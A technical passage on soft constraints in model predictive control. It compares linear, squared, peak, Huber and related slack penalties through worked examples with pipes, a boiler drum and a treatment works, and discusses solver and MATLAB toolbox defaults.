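If both searches produce the same plan, as they do for the tank, the violation is unavoidable and the shape of the penalty usually matters little. If the plans differ, the results show the trade-off. For the drum, someone who knows the boiler has to judge whether five fewer steps in violation are worth a peak twice as high.

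The test can miss some trade-offs. Suppose the only available plans have violations of (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0.5, 0.5). Both have a peak of 2, and the first has the shorter duration, so both searches select it. But the second is better under the linear and squared penalties, because its violations sum to 3 instead of 4 and their squares sum to 4.5 instead of 8.

A stricter test finds the smallest possible violation at each step, ignoring violations at the others. If one plan achieves all of these minimums, no other pattern of violations can have a lower penalty, as long as the penalty rises with the violations. In the tank, the minimums are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and running the pump at full power achieves them all. In the drum, the minimum is 2 in the first step and 0 in each of the others, but no plan achieves them all because the first requires u = 0 and the others require u = 2. The test takes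 one optimization per step, which is usually practical because the designer can run it offline.

Both tests should cover several starting states, including the largest disturbances the plant is likely to face, because a plant may have a trade-off in only some states. Neither test can detect chosen violations, which occur even though the limits can all be met. In the heating example, both tests would show that the room can stay within its limit for all three hours, yet the linear, squared and peak penalties each let it get too cold in a different pattern. When the limits can all be met, the designer also has to run the controller with its full objective and check whether it violates them anyway.

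## Linear and squared penalties on each violation

In the drum example, the linear penalty put the whole violation into one step, while the squared penalty left some violation in all six. The difference comes from the marginal penalty, which is the rate at which the penalty grows as a violation grows. For a linear penalty ws, where w is the weight and s is the slack, the marginal penalty is w for a violation of any size. For a squared penalty ws², it is 2ws, so it starts at zero and rises in proportion to the violation.

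| Violation | Marginal price, linear (w = 1) | Marginal price, squared (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |

The squared penalty is therefore the more lenient of the two for small violations and the stricter for large ones. (Some software defines the squared penalty as ½ws², which halves its marginal price, so it is worth checking the definition before copying a weight from one program to another.)

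### Sharing out an unavoidable violation

Suppose a town needs 4 more units of water than its five pipes can carry at their rated flows. The pipes also leak. All of the extra water sent down the first pipe arrives, but only 0.9 of it arrives through the second, 0.8 through the third, 0.7 through the fourth and 0.6 through the fifth. If s1 to s5 are the flows above each pipe's rating, they have to satisfy:

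1.0s1 + 0.9s2 + 0.8s3 + 0.7s4 + 0.6s5 = 4

Some violation is unavoidable, and the penalty determines which pipes it falls on. The weight makes no difference, because the objective contains nothing else.

With a linear penalty of weight 1, each unit delivered through the first pipe adds 1 to the total penalty. A unit delivered through the second adds 1/0.9, or 1.11, and one through the fifth adds 1.67. These amounts stay the same however much water each pipe carries, so the total penalty is lowest when the first pipe delivers all 4 units. The violations are then (4, 0, 0, 0, 0).

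That plan is poor under a squared penalty, because the marginal penalty in the first pipe has reached 8, while the first drop of excess in any other pipe adds almost nothing. Moving water out of the first pipe lowers the total penalty until one more delivered unit adds the same penalty through every pipe. This happens when each pipe's excess is proportional to the share of water it delivers, which gives excesses of about (1.21, 1.09, 0.97, 0.85, 0.73).

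The squared penalty reduces the largest violation from 4 to 1.21, but it overloads all five pipes. It also raises the total violation from 4 to 4.85, because more of the water goes through leaky pipes. The squared penalty gives the better plan if a pipe bursts at 2 units above its rating, but the linear penalty is better if the town has to inspect every overloaded pipe.

The two plans also react differently to small errors in the model. If the first pipe actually delivers 0.89 of its water, the plan with the linear penalty shifts its excess from that pipe to the second, which then carries 4.44 extra units. Under the squared penalty, no pipe's excess changes by more than 0.08. A controller that replans at every step with a linear penalty may therefore move a large violation back and forth between two limits when breaking either one incurs almost the same penalty.

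### Why a linear penalty does not always concentrate violations

The standard textbook *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe, 2004) explains that minimizing a sum of absolute values subject to m equations often gives a solution with only m non-zero entries. The pipes have to satisfy one equation, and the linear penalty overloads one pipe. With a hard cap of 2.5 units on the first pipe's excess, a second pipe is also overloaded, and the violations become (2.5, 1.67, 0, 0, 0).

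This is only a tendency. If none of the pipes leaked, the five violations would just have to add up to 4. The linear penalty would then be the same for (4, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and every other division of the 4 units, so the rest of the objective would determine the split. If the pipes are otherwise identical and pumping energy rises with the square of the flow, even a tiny weight on energy produces an equal split. If the objective contains only the penalty, the result depends on which of the tied plans the solver returns.

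Wu, Zhou and Braatz (2024), in *A Parallel Vector-form LDL⊤ Decomposition for Accelerating Execution-time-certified ℓ1-penalty Soft-constrained MPC*, argue that a linear penalty encourages solutions that satisfy as many constraints as possible. Solutions often do, but the penalty minimizes the sum of the violations, not their number. In the previous section's two-step example, it left both steps in violation at (2, 2), although (5, 0) was available.

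### A hundred errors under four penalties

Boyd and Vandenberghe show the effect of a penalty's shape in a larger problem, with 100 randomly generated equations in 30 unknowns. With so few unknowns, no solution satisfies all the equations, and each equation is left with an error, called a residual. They chose the unknowns four times, each time minimizing a different penalty summed over the 100 residuals, and drew a histogram of the residuals for each penalty.

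| Penalty on a residual of size u | What the histogram shows |
|---|---|
| Linear: u | Many residuals at or very near zero, and relatively more large ones |
| Squared: u² | Many modest residuals, and few large ones |
| Dead-zone: zero up to 0.5, then u − 0.5 | Many residuals at exactly 0.5 |
| Log-barrier: −log(1 − u²), infinite from 1 upwards | None above 1, otherwise similar to squared |

The first two rows show the same pattern as the pipes. Reducing a residual by a given amount lowers a linear penalty equally whether the residual is tiny or large, so it is worth removing the tiny ones completely. Thirty unknowns are generally enough to satisfy about 30 of the equations exactly, leaving the error in the remaining equations. A squared penalty falls only slightly when a residual drops from 0.1 to zero, but much more when one drops from 2 to 1.9.

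The dead-zone result implies that an unpenalized tolerance can in effect move the limit. For example, a designer might not penalize the first half degree below a room's minimum temperature, thinking nobody will notice it. If heating costs money, the room will then tend to sit half a degree below that minimum.

The log-barrier penalty spreads the violations and keeps each one below 1. This cap makes the problem infeasible again whenever a violation of 1 or more is unavoidable, which soft constraints are meant to prevent.

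Residuals can be positive or negative, while the slack for a violation only counts the excess over a limit. Boyd and Vandenberghe say that the same reasoning applies to problems like that of the pipes, where the penalty is on the variables themselves. They also describe their results on random data as typical.

### Results from a robot and a building

Morton and colleagues compared linear and squared penalties on a simulated humanoid robot. They recorded the optimization problems its controller had to solve over 500 time steps, then made problems infeasible by tightening one limit further than the others allowed, so only one limit had to be violated. Their own solver, which uses a linear penalty, violated one limit, while two solvers with squared penalties violated 28 and 29.

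The total violation was 2.51 with the linear penalty, and 147 and 3.10 with the two squared ones. The gap between the two squared penalties must come partly from other differences between the solvers, so the number of violated limits is more reliable evidence. That number also matters more for a robot, because when a task demands more torque than the motors can produce, the designer wants the controller to relax only the task.

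In buildings, the designer may want a violation spread over many time steps. Schwan, Lew and Plancher (2026), in *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections*, planned one summer day for a simulated building with two rooms, a battery and a cooling system, in 96 steps of 15 minutes. They put a squared penalty on temperatures outside the comfort range, because only large deviations matter much. For the battery, which should stay between 20% and 80% charged to limit wear, they combined a linear and a squared penalty. The temperature violations were spread over many steps, while the battery left its range on only a few.

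This is an illustration rather than a controlled comparison, because each limit had only one penalty and rooms warm more gradually than a battery charges. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the marginal penalties.

### Violations that pay for themselves

The penalty for each additional unit of excess also determines whether a controller breaks a limit that it could have kept. Suppose that on each of ten steps, exceeding a limit improves the rest of the objective by 2 for every unit of excess. The steps don't affect one another, and a second, hard limit lies 5 units beyond the first.

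With a linear weight of 3, each unit of violation gains 2 and incurs a penalty of 3, so the controller keeps to the limit on all ten steps. With a weight of 1.9, each unit gives a net gain of 0.1. That gain doesn't shrink as the violation grows, so the violation reaches the hard limit on every step. At a weight of exactly 2, no violation and the largest one allowed score the same.

With a squared penalty, a violation of s gains 2s and costs ws², and the difference is largest at s = 1/w:

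| Penalty | Violation on each step | Total over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, w = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, w = 1.9 | 5 | 50 |
| Squared, w = 1.9 | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| Squared, w = 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Squared, w = 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

As in the heating example, raising the weight on a squared penalty never removes the violation, because the first small part of it adds almost no penalty. But a badly chosen weight does less harm with a squared penalty than with a linear one. Lowering a linear weight from 2.1 to 1.9 raises the violation from 0 to 5 units, while the same change in a squared weight raises it from 0.48 to 0.53.

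Whether a permanent violation of 0.01 matters depends on the limit. A thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree couldn't detect a violation of 0.01 degrees. But if a regulator counts the hours over a limit, the violation matters a great deal, because all ten steps count. A designer who knows roughly how much can be gained from a violation can also move the limit inwards to compensate. With a gain of 2 and a squared weight of 10, setting the limit 0.1 units early brings the controller back to the original limit.

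### How large the weight has to be

In the example, the linear penalty becomes exact once its weight exceeds 2, the gain per unit of violation. For a limit inside a larger problem, the corresponding threshold is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable objective improves when the limit is relaxed slightly. The multiplier also includes indirect gains, such as energy saved three hours later because of a violation now.

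Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general result for convex problems, which include most linear MPC problems. If the linear weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier, softening the limits doesn't change the best achievable objective. If the weight is strictly larger, the softened problem also has the same solutions as the hard one. The tie at a weight of 2 is the case where the weight equals the largest multiplier, and keeping the limit is one of several equally good plans.

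The weight is hard to choose because it has to exceed the multipliers in every state from which the limits can be met. Jerez and colleagues note that this bound is generally unknown in advance, so designers tune the weight. Morton and colleagues found that the multipliers in their robot problems were often no larger than 1, and they suggest a default weight of around 1,000 for robot control. In a collection of deliberately difficult optimization problems, however, a weight of 1,000 would have made the penalty exact for half the problems, and a weight of a million for 89%.

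Setting a very large weight to be safe creates other problems. Morton and colleagues warn that numerical conditioning becomes a concern above about 100 million, meaning rounding errors can start to affect the answer. Wills and Heath, in *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control*, caution that too small a linear term can lose exactness but a large one may do harm.

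With a squared penalty, the designer needs to decide how much violation is tolerable. If a violation gains G per unit, keeping it below e requires a weight of at least G/(2e). A gain of 2 and a tolerance of 0.001 require a weight of 1,000, and each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplies the weight by ten. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) reports that existing soft-constrained controllers can become less stable when the squared weight is large.

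Stability was an early argument for the linear penalty. De Oliveira and Biegler (1994), in *Constraint handing and stability properties of model‐predictive control*, showed that hard limits on a plant's outputs can make the controlled plant unstable, whatever the tuning. They compared linear, squared and peak penalties as remedies and found that with the exact linear penalty, the controller had the same stability characteristics as one without constraints. This may be because a linear penalty's slope stays constant once a limit is broken, whereas a squared penalty's slope grows with the violation, which changes how strongly the controller reacts to the state of the plant.

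### Combining the two shapes

A designer can add the two penalties, as Schwan and colleagues did for the battery. The penalty a·s + b·s² has slope a + 2b·s, which starts at a and rises with s. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net. It is exact if a exceeds the multiplier, and it still discourages large violations when some violation is unavoidable.

The squared term also limits the size of the violation if the linear weight is too low. In the example with a gain of 2, the violation reached 5 units with a linear weight of 1.9. Adding a squared term with a weight of 1 reduces it to 0.05 units.

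The Huber penalty joins the shapes in the opposite order. It is squared up to a chosen size M and continues beyond M as a straight line with the slope it had reached, so its marginal price rises from zero and then levels off. It is not exact, because small violations are still almost free. For the pipes, the four penalties give:

| Penalty | Violations | Peak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
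| Linear plus squared: s + 0.1s² | 2.14, 1.43, 0.71, 0, 0 | 2.14 | 4.29 |
| Huber: s² up to 1, then 2s − 1 | 1.7, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Squared | 1.21, 1.09, 0.97, 0.85, 0.73 | 1.21 | 4.85 |

The mixed penalty leaves the two leakiest pipes within their ratings. The Huber penalty overloads all five pipes slightly and puts the rest of the excess into the first. If the town needed 10 extra units instead of 4, the Huber penalty would raise only the first pipe's excess, to 7.7, while the squared penalty would multiply all five excesses by 2.5.

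The Huber penalty is useful when one violation is very large and the controller can do little about it. Boyd and Vandenberghe illustrate this by fitting a straight line to 42 points, two of which lie far from the rest. A squared penalty tilts the line towards those two, making it fit the other 40 less well. With a Huber penalty, the line stays close to the 40.

The same thing can happen in control. Suppose a fault causes a violation of 10 units on one step, and the only way to reduce it by one unit is to add one unit of violation to each of four other steps. The linear penalty gives (10, 0, 0, 0, 0). The squared penalty gives (8, 2, 2, 2, 2), which breaks the limit on four more steps and raises the total violation from 10 to 16. The Huber penalty from the table gives (9.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

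Schwan and colleagues used a Huber penalty for violations of a limit on how fast the cooling system changes its power, which is meant to reduce wear. They wanted to tolerate small violations without letting a large one dominate the plan. A Huber penalty would be a bad choice where deep violations are dangerous. If each extra unit of violation improves the rest of the objective by more than the penalty's maximum slope, the violation grows until it reaches the next limit, as it does when a linear weight is too low.

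### What solvers do with the slacks

The linear penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from zero to w. Many optimization methods rely on slopes that change smoothly. Introducing a slack variable s avoids the kink, because the optimizer then minimizes ws, which is linear in s, subject to g(x) ≤ s and s ≥ 0.

A linear penalty needs the condition s ≥ 0. Without it, the optimizer could make s negative wherever there is room to spare, and the penalty would reward staying far inside the limit. A squared penalty is positive for negative slacks too, so the best slack is never negative and the condition is unnecessary.

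For this reason, the shapes differ in how much they add to the problem. In the standard formulation that Schwan and colleagues describe, each limit with an upper and a lower bound needs:

| Penalty | Extra variables | Extra constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 1 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 2 |
| Linear plus squared | 1 | 2 |
| Huber | 2 | 2 |

A squared penalty can be used without slacks. Frey, Baumgärtner and Diehl (2023), in *Gauss-Newton Runge-Kutta Integration for Efficient Discretization of Optimal Control Problems*, add the squared excess directly to the cost, which works because its slope has no jump. They note that a Huber penalty would also be suitable, but that a linear one would need slacks. Because the penalty is part of a continuous cost, it can also count violations between the time steps of the plan, where controllers usually don't check limits.

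Numerical stability can be another reason to include a squared term in very fast controllers. Jerez and colleagues designed controllers that can compute a new action more than a million times a second on cheap chips. The controllers use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point. Exactness does not require a squared term, but their guarantee of numerical stability does, so they use both linear and squared penalties.

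Newer solvers avoid most of the extra computation. HPIPM, a solver built for predictive control (Frison and Diehl, 2020), has separate slacks for the upper and lower bounds at each time step, each with its own linear and squared weight. Setting one weight to zero makes the penalty purely linear or purely squared, and different weights for the two bounds suit limits like those on voltage. The solver eliminates the slacks before the demanding part of the calculation, and the work this takes grows only in proportion to the number of slacks.

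Schwan and colleagues leave the slacks out of the problem altogether. Their solver alternates between two steps: it solves a simpler problem that ignores the limits, then pulls each quantity that exceeds its limit back towards it. Only the second step depends on the penalty. With all weights and the solver's step setting equal to 1, and with the squared penalty defined as ½s², one such pull has these effects:

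| Penalty | Rule | An excess of 3 becomes | An excess of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Remove it all | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | Halve it | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Linear | Subtract 1, but stop at zero | 2 | 0 |
| Linear plus squared | Subtract 1, then halve | 1 | 0 |
| Huber, M = 1 | Halve it up to 2, subtract 1 above that | 2 | 0.25 |

The linear rule can set a small excess to exactly zero, while the squared rule only shrinks it. On the building example, this method took 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 14.5 for the standard formulation. At that speed, ease of computation is little reason to choose one penalty over another for a building.

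Software defaults may matter more than deliberate choices of penalty. When a user selects soft constraints, the toolbox in *Flexible development and evaluation of machine-learning-supported optimal control and estimation methods* (2022) automatically adds slacks with a squared penalty and a maximum violation. Users who keep this default will get the small, persistent violations that a squared penalty produces.

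### Recognizing a wrong choice in a log

An operator can often tell from a controller's records that the penalty has the wrong shape or weight:

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A small, steady excess on many steps, even on quiet days | A squared penalty, with violations that pay for themselves | Add a linear term, or move the limit inwards |
| No excess for weeks, then one that runs to the next limit when energy prices change | A linear weight just above the usual gain | Raise the weight, and add a squared term as a safeguard |
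| A deep excess that jumps between limits from one plan to the next | A linear penalty with nearly equal alternatives | Add a squared term |
| Many limits slightly exceeded during a fault that affected only one | A squared penalty | Use a linear penalty, with higher weights on the limits that matter most |
| An excess that keeps stopping at the same small value | An unpenalized tolerance | Remove the tolerance, or set the limit tighter by the same amount |

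Sensor noise can also produce small violations near a limit. The operator can rule this out by checking the controller's plans as well as the measurements, because a violation that the controller chose will appear in both.

If the solver records its multipliers, they give an earlier warning. Morton and colleagues point out that under a linear penalty, a limit's multiplier can never exceed the penalty weight, and equals it when the limit is violated. A multiplier that regularly climbs to 900 under a weight of 1,000 therefore suggests that the weight will soon be too low, even if the controller has not yet violated the limit. A squared penalty gives no such warning, because the multiplier equals the marginal penalty, 2ws, so any multiplier above zero means that the plan already contains a violation.

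To find out whether the controller could have avoided a violation, the designer can take the state recorded just before it and solve the problem again with all the penalty weights ten times higher. If the limits could have been met, a linear penalty with a large enough weight will give no violation, and a squared penalty will give about a tenth of the original violation. If the violation hardly changes, it was probably unavoidable, and a higher weight will not help.

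## Penalising only the largest violation

A peak penalty needs only one slack for everything it covers. If g_t(x) is the amount by which plan x exceeds the limit at step t, the softened problem is:

minimize f(x) + ws, subject to g_t(x) ≤ s at every step t, and s ≥ 0

The shared slack has to be at least as large as the worst violation, and the penalty depends only on that slack. If a plan exceeds the limit by 3 units on one step, it can do the same on every other step without further penalty. In effect, the slack moves the limit outwards on every step, and the controller can use all the extra room.

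For the five pipes in the previous section, the peak penalty gives an excess of 1 in every pipe, and no plan has a smaller peak. But the total excess is 5, more than under any of the other penalties, because the leakiest pipe carries as much extra water as the one that doesn't leak.

### Why the weight has to be larger

In an example from the previous section, each unit of violation gained 2 on each of ten steps. A linear penalty on each step prevented these violations once its weight exceeded 2. A linear penalty on the peak needs a weight above 20 to prevent them, because one unit of slack permits one unit of violation on all ten steps, for a total gain of 20.

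Richards notes in *Fast Model Predictive Control with Soft Constraints* (2013) that the per-step and peak penalties can both be exact if their weights are large enough. The per-step weight has to exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier, while the peak weight has to exceed the sum of the multipliers.

With the hard limit still 5 units beyond the first, the penalties compare as follows:

| Penalty | Violation on each step | Total over ten steps |
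|---|---|---|
| Linear on each step, w = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear on the peak, w = 3 | 5 | 50 |
| Linear on the peak, w = 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared on each step, w = 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Squared on the peak, w = 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Squared on the peak, w = 100 | 0.1 | 1 |

Replacing separate slacks with a shared one while keeping the old weight therefore weakens the penalty, here by a factor of ten. Lengthening the horizon can have the same effect. If the plan grows from ten steps to twenty and each step still gains 2, the threshold for the linear peak penalty rises from 20 to 40. With a weight of 30, the shorter plan would stay within the limit, but the longer one would violate it on all twenty steps.

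### How many limits hold

When the limits conflict, a peak penalty tends to leave many of them violated. In *Interior-point methods*, a chapter of their textbook, Boyd and Vandenberghe took 100 linear inequalities in 50 variables that could not all be satisfied at once. The point with the smallest peak violation satisfied 39 of them, while the point with the smallest total violation satisfied 79.

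To minimize the largest violation, an optimizer has to reduce it until a second is equally large, then reduce both until they equal a third, and so on. With 50 variables, this generally stops when 51 inequalities are tied for the largest violation, so most of the 61 violations in the example were probably the same size. An optimizer that minimizes the total violation can instead use the 50 variables to satisfy roughly 50 inequalities exactly at their limits.

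The exact counts come from one set of random data and would differ in another problem. But Boyd and Vandenberghe say that minimizing the total violation often leaves only a few inequalities unsatisfied, which helps with diagnosis because the solution identifies a large group of inequalities that can hold together. A positive minimum for the largest violation shows only that the full set can't hold at once.

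The shared slack is still useful as a feasibility test. If the designer removes the condition s ≥ 0 and minimizes s alone, a negative minimum means some plan meets every limit with room to spare, and a positive minimum means no plan meets them all. The solver can stop as soon as it finds a plan with a negative s. The result is less clear when the minimum is close to zero, because a solver can only establish that the limits hold to within its tolerance.

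### Sharing across limits or across time

A slack can be shared by several limits at the same step, by several steps of the same limit, or by both. These choices permit different violations. Suppose a plan leaves room A too cold by 2, 1 and 0 degrees over three hours, and room B by 0, 1 and 3 degrees. With a linear penalty of weight 1, the options are:

| Slacks | Number | Penalty | Violations allowed for that penalty: room A | Room B |
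|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each room and hour | 6 | 7 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| One for each hour | 3 | 6 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| One for each room | 2 | 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3 |
| One for everything | 1 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

With one slack per hour, a cold hour in room B lets room A get equally cold in the same hour at no extra penalty, but every further cold hour still adds to the penalty. This suits two limits that protect the same thing, such as limits on the readings of two thermometers in one store room. With one slack per room, the rooms are penalised independently, but the length of a cold spell doesn't affect the penalty.

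Solver speed also affects the choice. Richards describes a standard version with one slack per step, shared by all the soft limits at that step. He notes that a single slack for the whole horizon would add fewer variables but destroy the banded structure that makes his solver fast. That structure requires each step's variables to interact only with those of neighbouring steps, but a slack shared across the horizon interacts with the variables at every step.

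Some software doesn't allow a shared slack. In *Symmetric slack*, a thread on the forum of the control package acados, Joris asked whether a limit's upper and lower bounds could share one. The answer was no, because acados relies on HPIPM, which uses separate slacks for the two bounds.

### The default in MATLAB

The MPC toolbox for MATLAB takes the opposite approach. MathWorks' *QP Optimization Problem for Linear MPC*, from the R2026b documentation, gives the controller a single slack ε, which covers all the soft limits and all the steps of the horizon. The penalty is ρε², where ρ is a weight. An upper limit on an output y becomes:

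y ≤ y_max + εV

V is a softness setting that can differ between limits and between steps, and the variables are scaled to have no units. The slack is therefore the largest violation after each one is divided by its V. A V of zero makes the limit hard. MathWorks' *Specify Constraints* suggests values from 0.05 for a nearly hard limit to 20 for a very soft one, with 1 for average softness.

A user of the toolbox asked why a violation that lasts several steps is penalised no more than one that lasts a single step. Kyle Rawding replied in *MPC: Only one constraint active at one time?* (2021) that MathWorks had chosen a single slack to save computation. With two outputs and ten steps, separate slacks would add 20 variables to the problem instead of one. The drawback, he wrote, is that the controller concentrates on avoiding the worst violation.

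In his example, one output has V = 10 and another has V = 1. If the second exceeds its limit by 0.3, the slack is 0.3, and the first can exceed its limit by 3 without further penalty. The two limits may be unrelated, so a fault in one part of a plant can loosen the limits in another.

Because the slack is squared, the penalty is not exact at any weight. MathWorks says the penalty "discourages, but does not prevent" violations that the controller could have avoided. Hovd recommends a squared term to keep the problem easy to solve and a linear term large enough to make the penalty exact, but the default has only the squared term.

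In practice, other parts of the objective may limit violations that the slack penalty ignores. The toolbox's standard objective can also penalize the squared distance between each output and its target at every step. If the target is inside the limit, this term favors bringing the output back even when the slack penalty does not. An output with a limit but no target lacks this protection, so it is the one to check first in simulation.

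MathWorks suggests choosing ρ so that the penalty for a tolerable violation is 10 to 100 times the usual size of the rest of the objective. If violations are still too large, the designer can raise ρ by a factor of 2 to 5. A much larger ρ can distort the control actions when a violation occurs. Raising ρ does not make the duration of a violation more important.

Nonlinear controllers have different defaults. According to *Nonlinear MPC hard constraints*, an answer on MathWorks' user forum, a custom objective replaces the standard one by default, and the controller then treats every limit as hard. A designer who adds a custom objective may therefore accidentally remove the soft constraints.

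### What happens when the controller replans

The violations discussed so far occur within a single plan. An MPC controller carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again, which matters more for a peak penalty than for a sum. A violation adds the same amount to a sum whatever happened earlier, but it adds nothing to a peak penalty if the plan already contains a larger one. The next plan may no longer include the step where that larger violation occurred.

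In the earlier heating example, letting the room cool by one degree saved 30, 60 and 30 cents in three successive hours. With a peak penalty of 50 cents per degree, the plan was (3, 3, 3). Suppose the controller replans each hour for the rest of the three-hour period:

| Hour | Saving per degree over the remaining hours | Penalty per degree | Violation in that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 cents | 50 cents | 3 |
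| 2 | 90 cents | 50 cents | 3 |
| 3 | 30 cents | 50 cents | 0 |

The room is therefore cold for two hours instead of three. In the third hour, the controller no longer counts the earlier peak, so the same penalty applies again and exceeds one hour's saving. If each new plan counted the largest violation so far, repeating that violation in the third hour would add no penalty, and the result would be (3, 3, 3) again.

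Forgetting also helps in the tank example, where a peak penalty allowed the pump to stop after one step. The next plan starts from a lower level, and minimizing its peak requires pumping at full power again. Repeated replanning therefore lowers the level as fast as possible, although no single plan had to do so.

This works only if the controller can affect the step with the largest violation. MathWorks gives the example of a plant that takes five steps to respond, and warns that limits on those steps, even soft ones, may make the controller behave unexpectedly. For example, if the steps share one slack and the output will stay 2 units too high for five steps whatever the controller does, the slack is at least 2, so staying 2 units too high from the sixth step onwards adds nothing to the penalty. The situation is the same at the next step, so the controller may never act. The designer should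 start the limit at the first step that the controller can influence.

The boiler drum has a similar problem even without a delay. Its best plan under a peak penalty was to make no correction. Each new plan also makes no correction, so the six planned violations of 2 can become a permanent violation of 2.

A violation can also last longer than planned when the controller does act. Suppose a treatment works has to discharge 6 units of water above its permitted flow. It can store the water for a while, but each plan has to empty the store within three steps. The smallest peak comes from the plan (2, 2, 2). After the first step, 4 units remain, and the new plan spreads them over three steps again:

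| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens | 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

The discharge shrinks by a third at each step and never reaches zero, although every plan ends in three steps. A squared penalty would do the same here, because it also divides the water equally. If the store has to be empty by a particular time, the designer should fix that time instead of letting it move forward with the horizon.

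This makes a peak penalty harder to recognize from measurements. The plans typically show a plateau, with many steps at the same excess, but the measured violations may decline steadily, so an operator should also look at the stored plans.

### Weights that change along the horizon

Penalising later violations more heavily can bring the plan closer to what happens. Each step t gets a weight w_t, and the slack must be at least w_t × g_t(x) at every step. The penalty then depends on the largest weighted violation.

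For the treatment works, suppose the weights double at each step. The best plan makes the three weighted violations equal, so each violation is half the one before:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 3.43 | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0 |
| What happens | 3.43 | 1.47 | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The actual discharge now follows the plan much more closely. After three steps, 0.47 units remain in the store, compared with 1.78 under equal weights. But the peak has risen from 2 to 3.43, which may defeat the purpose of a peak penalty if the largest discharge causes the harm.

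Hovd and Braatz tested this approach on two plants with several inputs and outputs and an inverse response. They chose time-dependent weights that made the predictions match the plants' behaviour under replanning. The weights reduced violations of the output limits, and the controllers with a peak penalty performed much better with them than without them.

The weights matter for an inverse response, as in the boiler drum. If the first step has a weight of 1 and the other five have a weight of 3, the controller balances 2 + u against 3(2 − u). The best correction is u = 1, and the planned violations are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). If the other five steps have a weight of 5 instead, the best correction is u = 4/3, the same as under the squared penalty.

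In MATLAB's toolbox, a designer can get the same effect by giving early steps a larger V than later ones, since dividing a violation by V is the same as multiplying it by 1/V. MathWorks also suggests using a limit that is loose early in the horizon and tighter later, or having no limit for some steps. With those options, the early violation adds nothing to the penalty until it passes the looser limit, so the designer needs to know how large a violation is safe.

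Varying weights make a controller harder to tune. MathWorks' *Setting Time-Varying Weights and Constraints with MPC Designer* recommends keeping the weights on targets and control actions constant unless the application has unusual characteristics. An inverse response seems a good enough reason to vary the penalty on violations.

### A peak over an unlimited future

A peak penalty can cover an infinite horizon because a single slack can bound infinitely many violations. According to *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances*, Zheng and Morari penalised the largest violation over the whole future in 1995 for linear plants that are stable without control. This kept the controlled plant stable from any starting state. Penalising each future violation separately can give a similar guarantee, but the calculation is more complex.

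The same paper compares its own method with three controllers that use slacks, on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper, with soft limits on position and velocity. Its method plans from an imaginary starting state that allows the limits to hold, and penalizes the distance between that state and the real one. One of the three slack controllers could no longer find a feasible plan once the mass started more than about 2% beyond the region where the hard limits can be met. Another treats violations beyond the horizon much as Zheng and Morari did, and the third uses squared penalties throughout.

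When started about 1.5 times as far out as that edge, these two controllers reduced violations by 5–8% relative to the paper's own method, but their overall control costs were 2.4% and 9% higher. The reduction probably comes from penalising violations directly, since both controllers achieved it and only one penalised the peak violation. The experiment gives no reason to prefer penalising the peak to penalising the sum.

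### Penalizing the k largest violations

A designer who cares mainly about deep violations, but also about how long they last, can penalise the average of the k largest violations. With k = 1 this is the peak, and with k equal to the number of steps it is the total divided by that number. If a controller works in five-minute steps and the worst 20 minutes do most of the harm, k = 4 is a natural choice, though the four steps don't have to be consecutive.

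For the record (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) and k = 3, the average of the three largest violations is 2. The last three violations can each rise to 1, the size of the third largest, without changing this average. Under a peak penalty, they could each rise to 3 without changing the penalty.

The optimizer doesn't need to sort the violations. If v_t is the violation at step t, the sum of the k largest is the smallest possible value of:

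kt* + sum of r_t, subject to r_t ≥ v_t − t* and r_t ≥ 0

The optimizer chooses the threshold t*, and r_t is the part of the violation at step t that lies above it. In the example, t* = 1 gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, the sum of the three largest violations. Dividing by k gives their average. The formula is linear, so the only added difficulty is one extra variable per step and one for the threshold.

A larger k also lowers the weight needed to make the penalty exact. On the ten steps with a gain of 2, a linear weight on the sum of the k largest violations has to exceed both 2 and 20/k, so the threshold is 20 for k = 1, 5 for k = 4 and 2 for k = 10.

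However, an intermediate k doesn't always lead to an intermediate plan. For the boiler drum, the sum of the k largest violations is 2k + (2 − k)u. With k = 1 the best plan makes no correction, with k = 3 or more it makes the full correction, and with k = 2 all corrections give the same sum. The pipes behave similarly. Up to k = 3 every pipe has an excess of 1, and at k = 5 the first pipe has all the excess.

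Adding a linear penalty to the peak can give an intermediate result. If the penalty on the pipes is the peak plus the total, with equal weights, the first four pipes each have an excess of 1.18 and the leakiest has none. The total excess falls from 5 to 4.71. But for the drum, this combination also switches directly between no correction and full correction.

### Smooth versions of the maximum

A smooth approximation to the maximum gives more gradual control. Richards uses the Kreisselmeier–Steinhauser function, which for violations v_1 to v_n is:

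(1/ρ) × log(e^(ρv_1) + … + e^(ρv_n))

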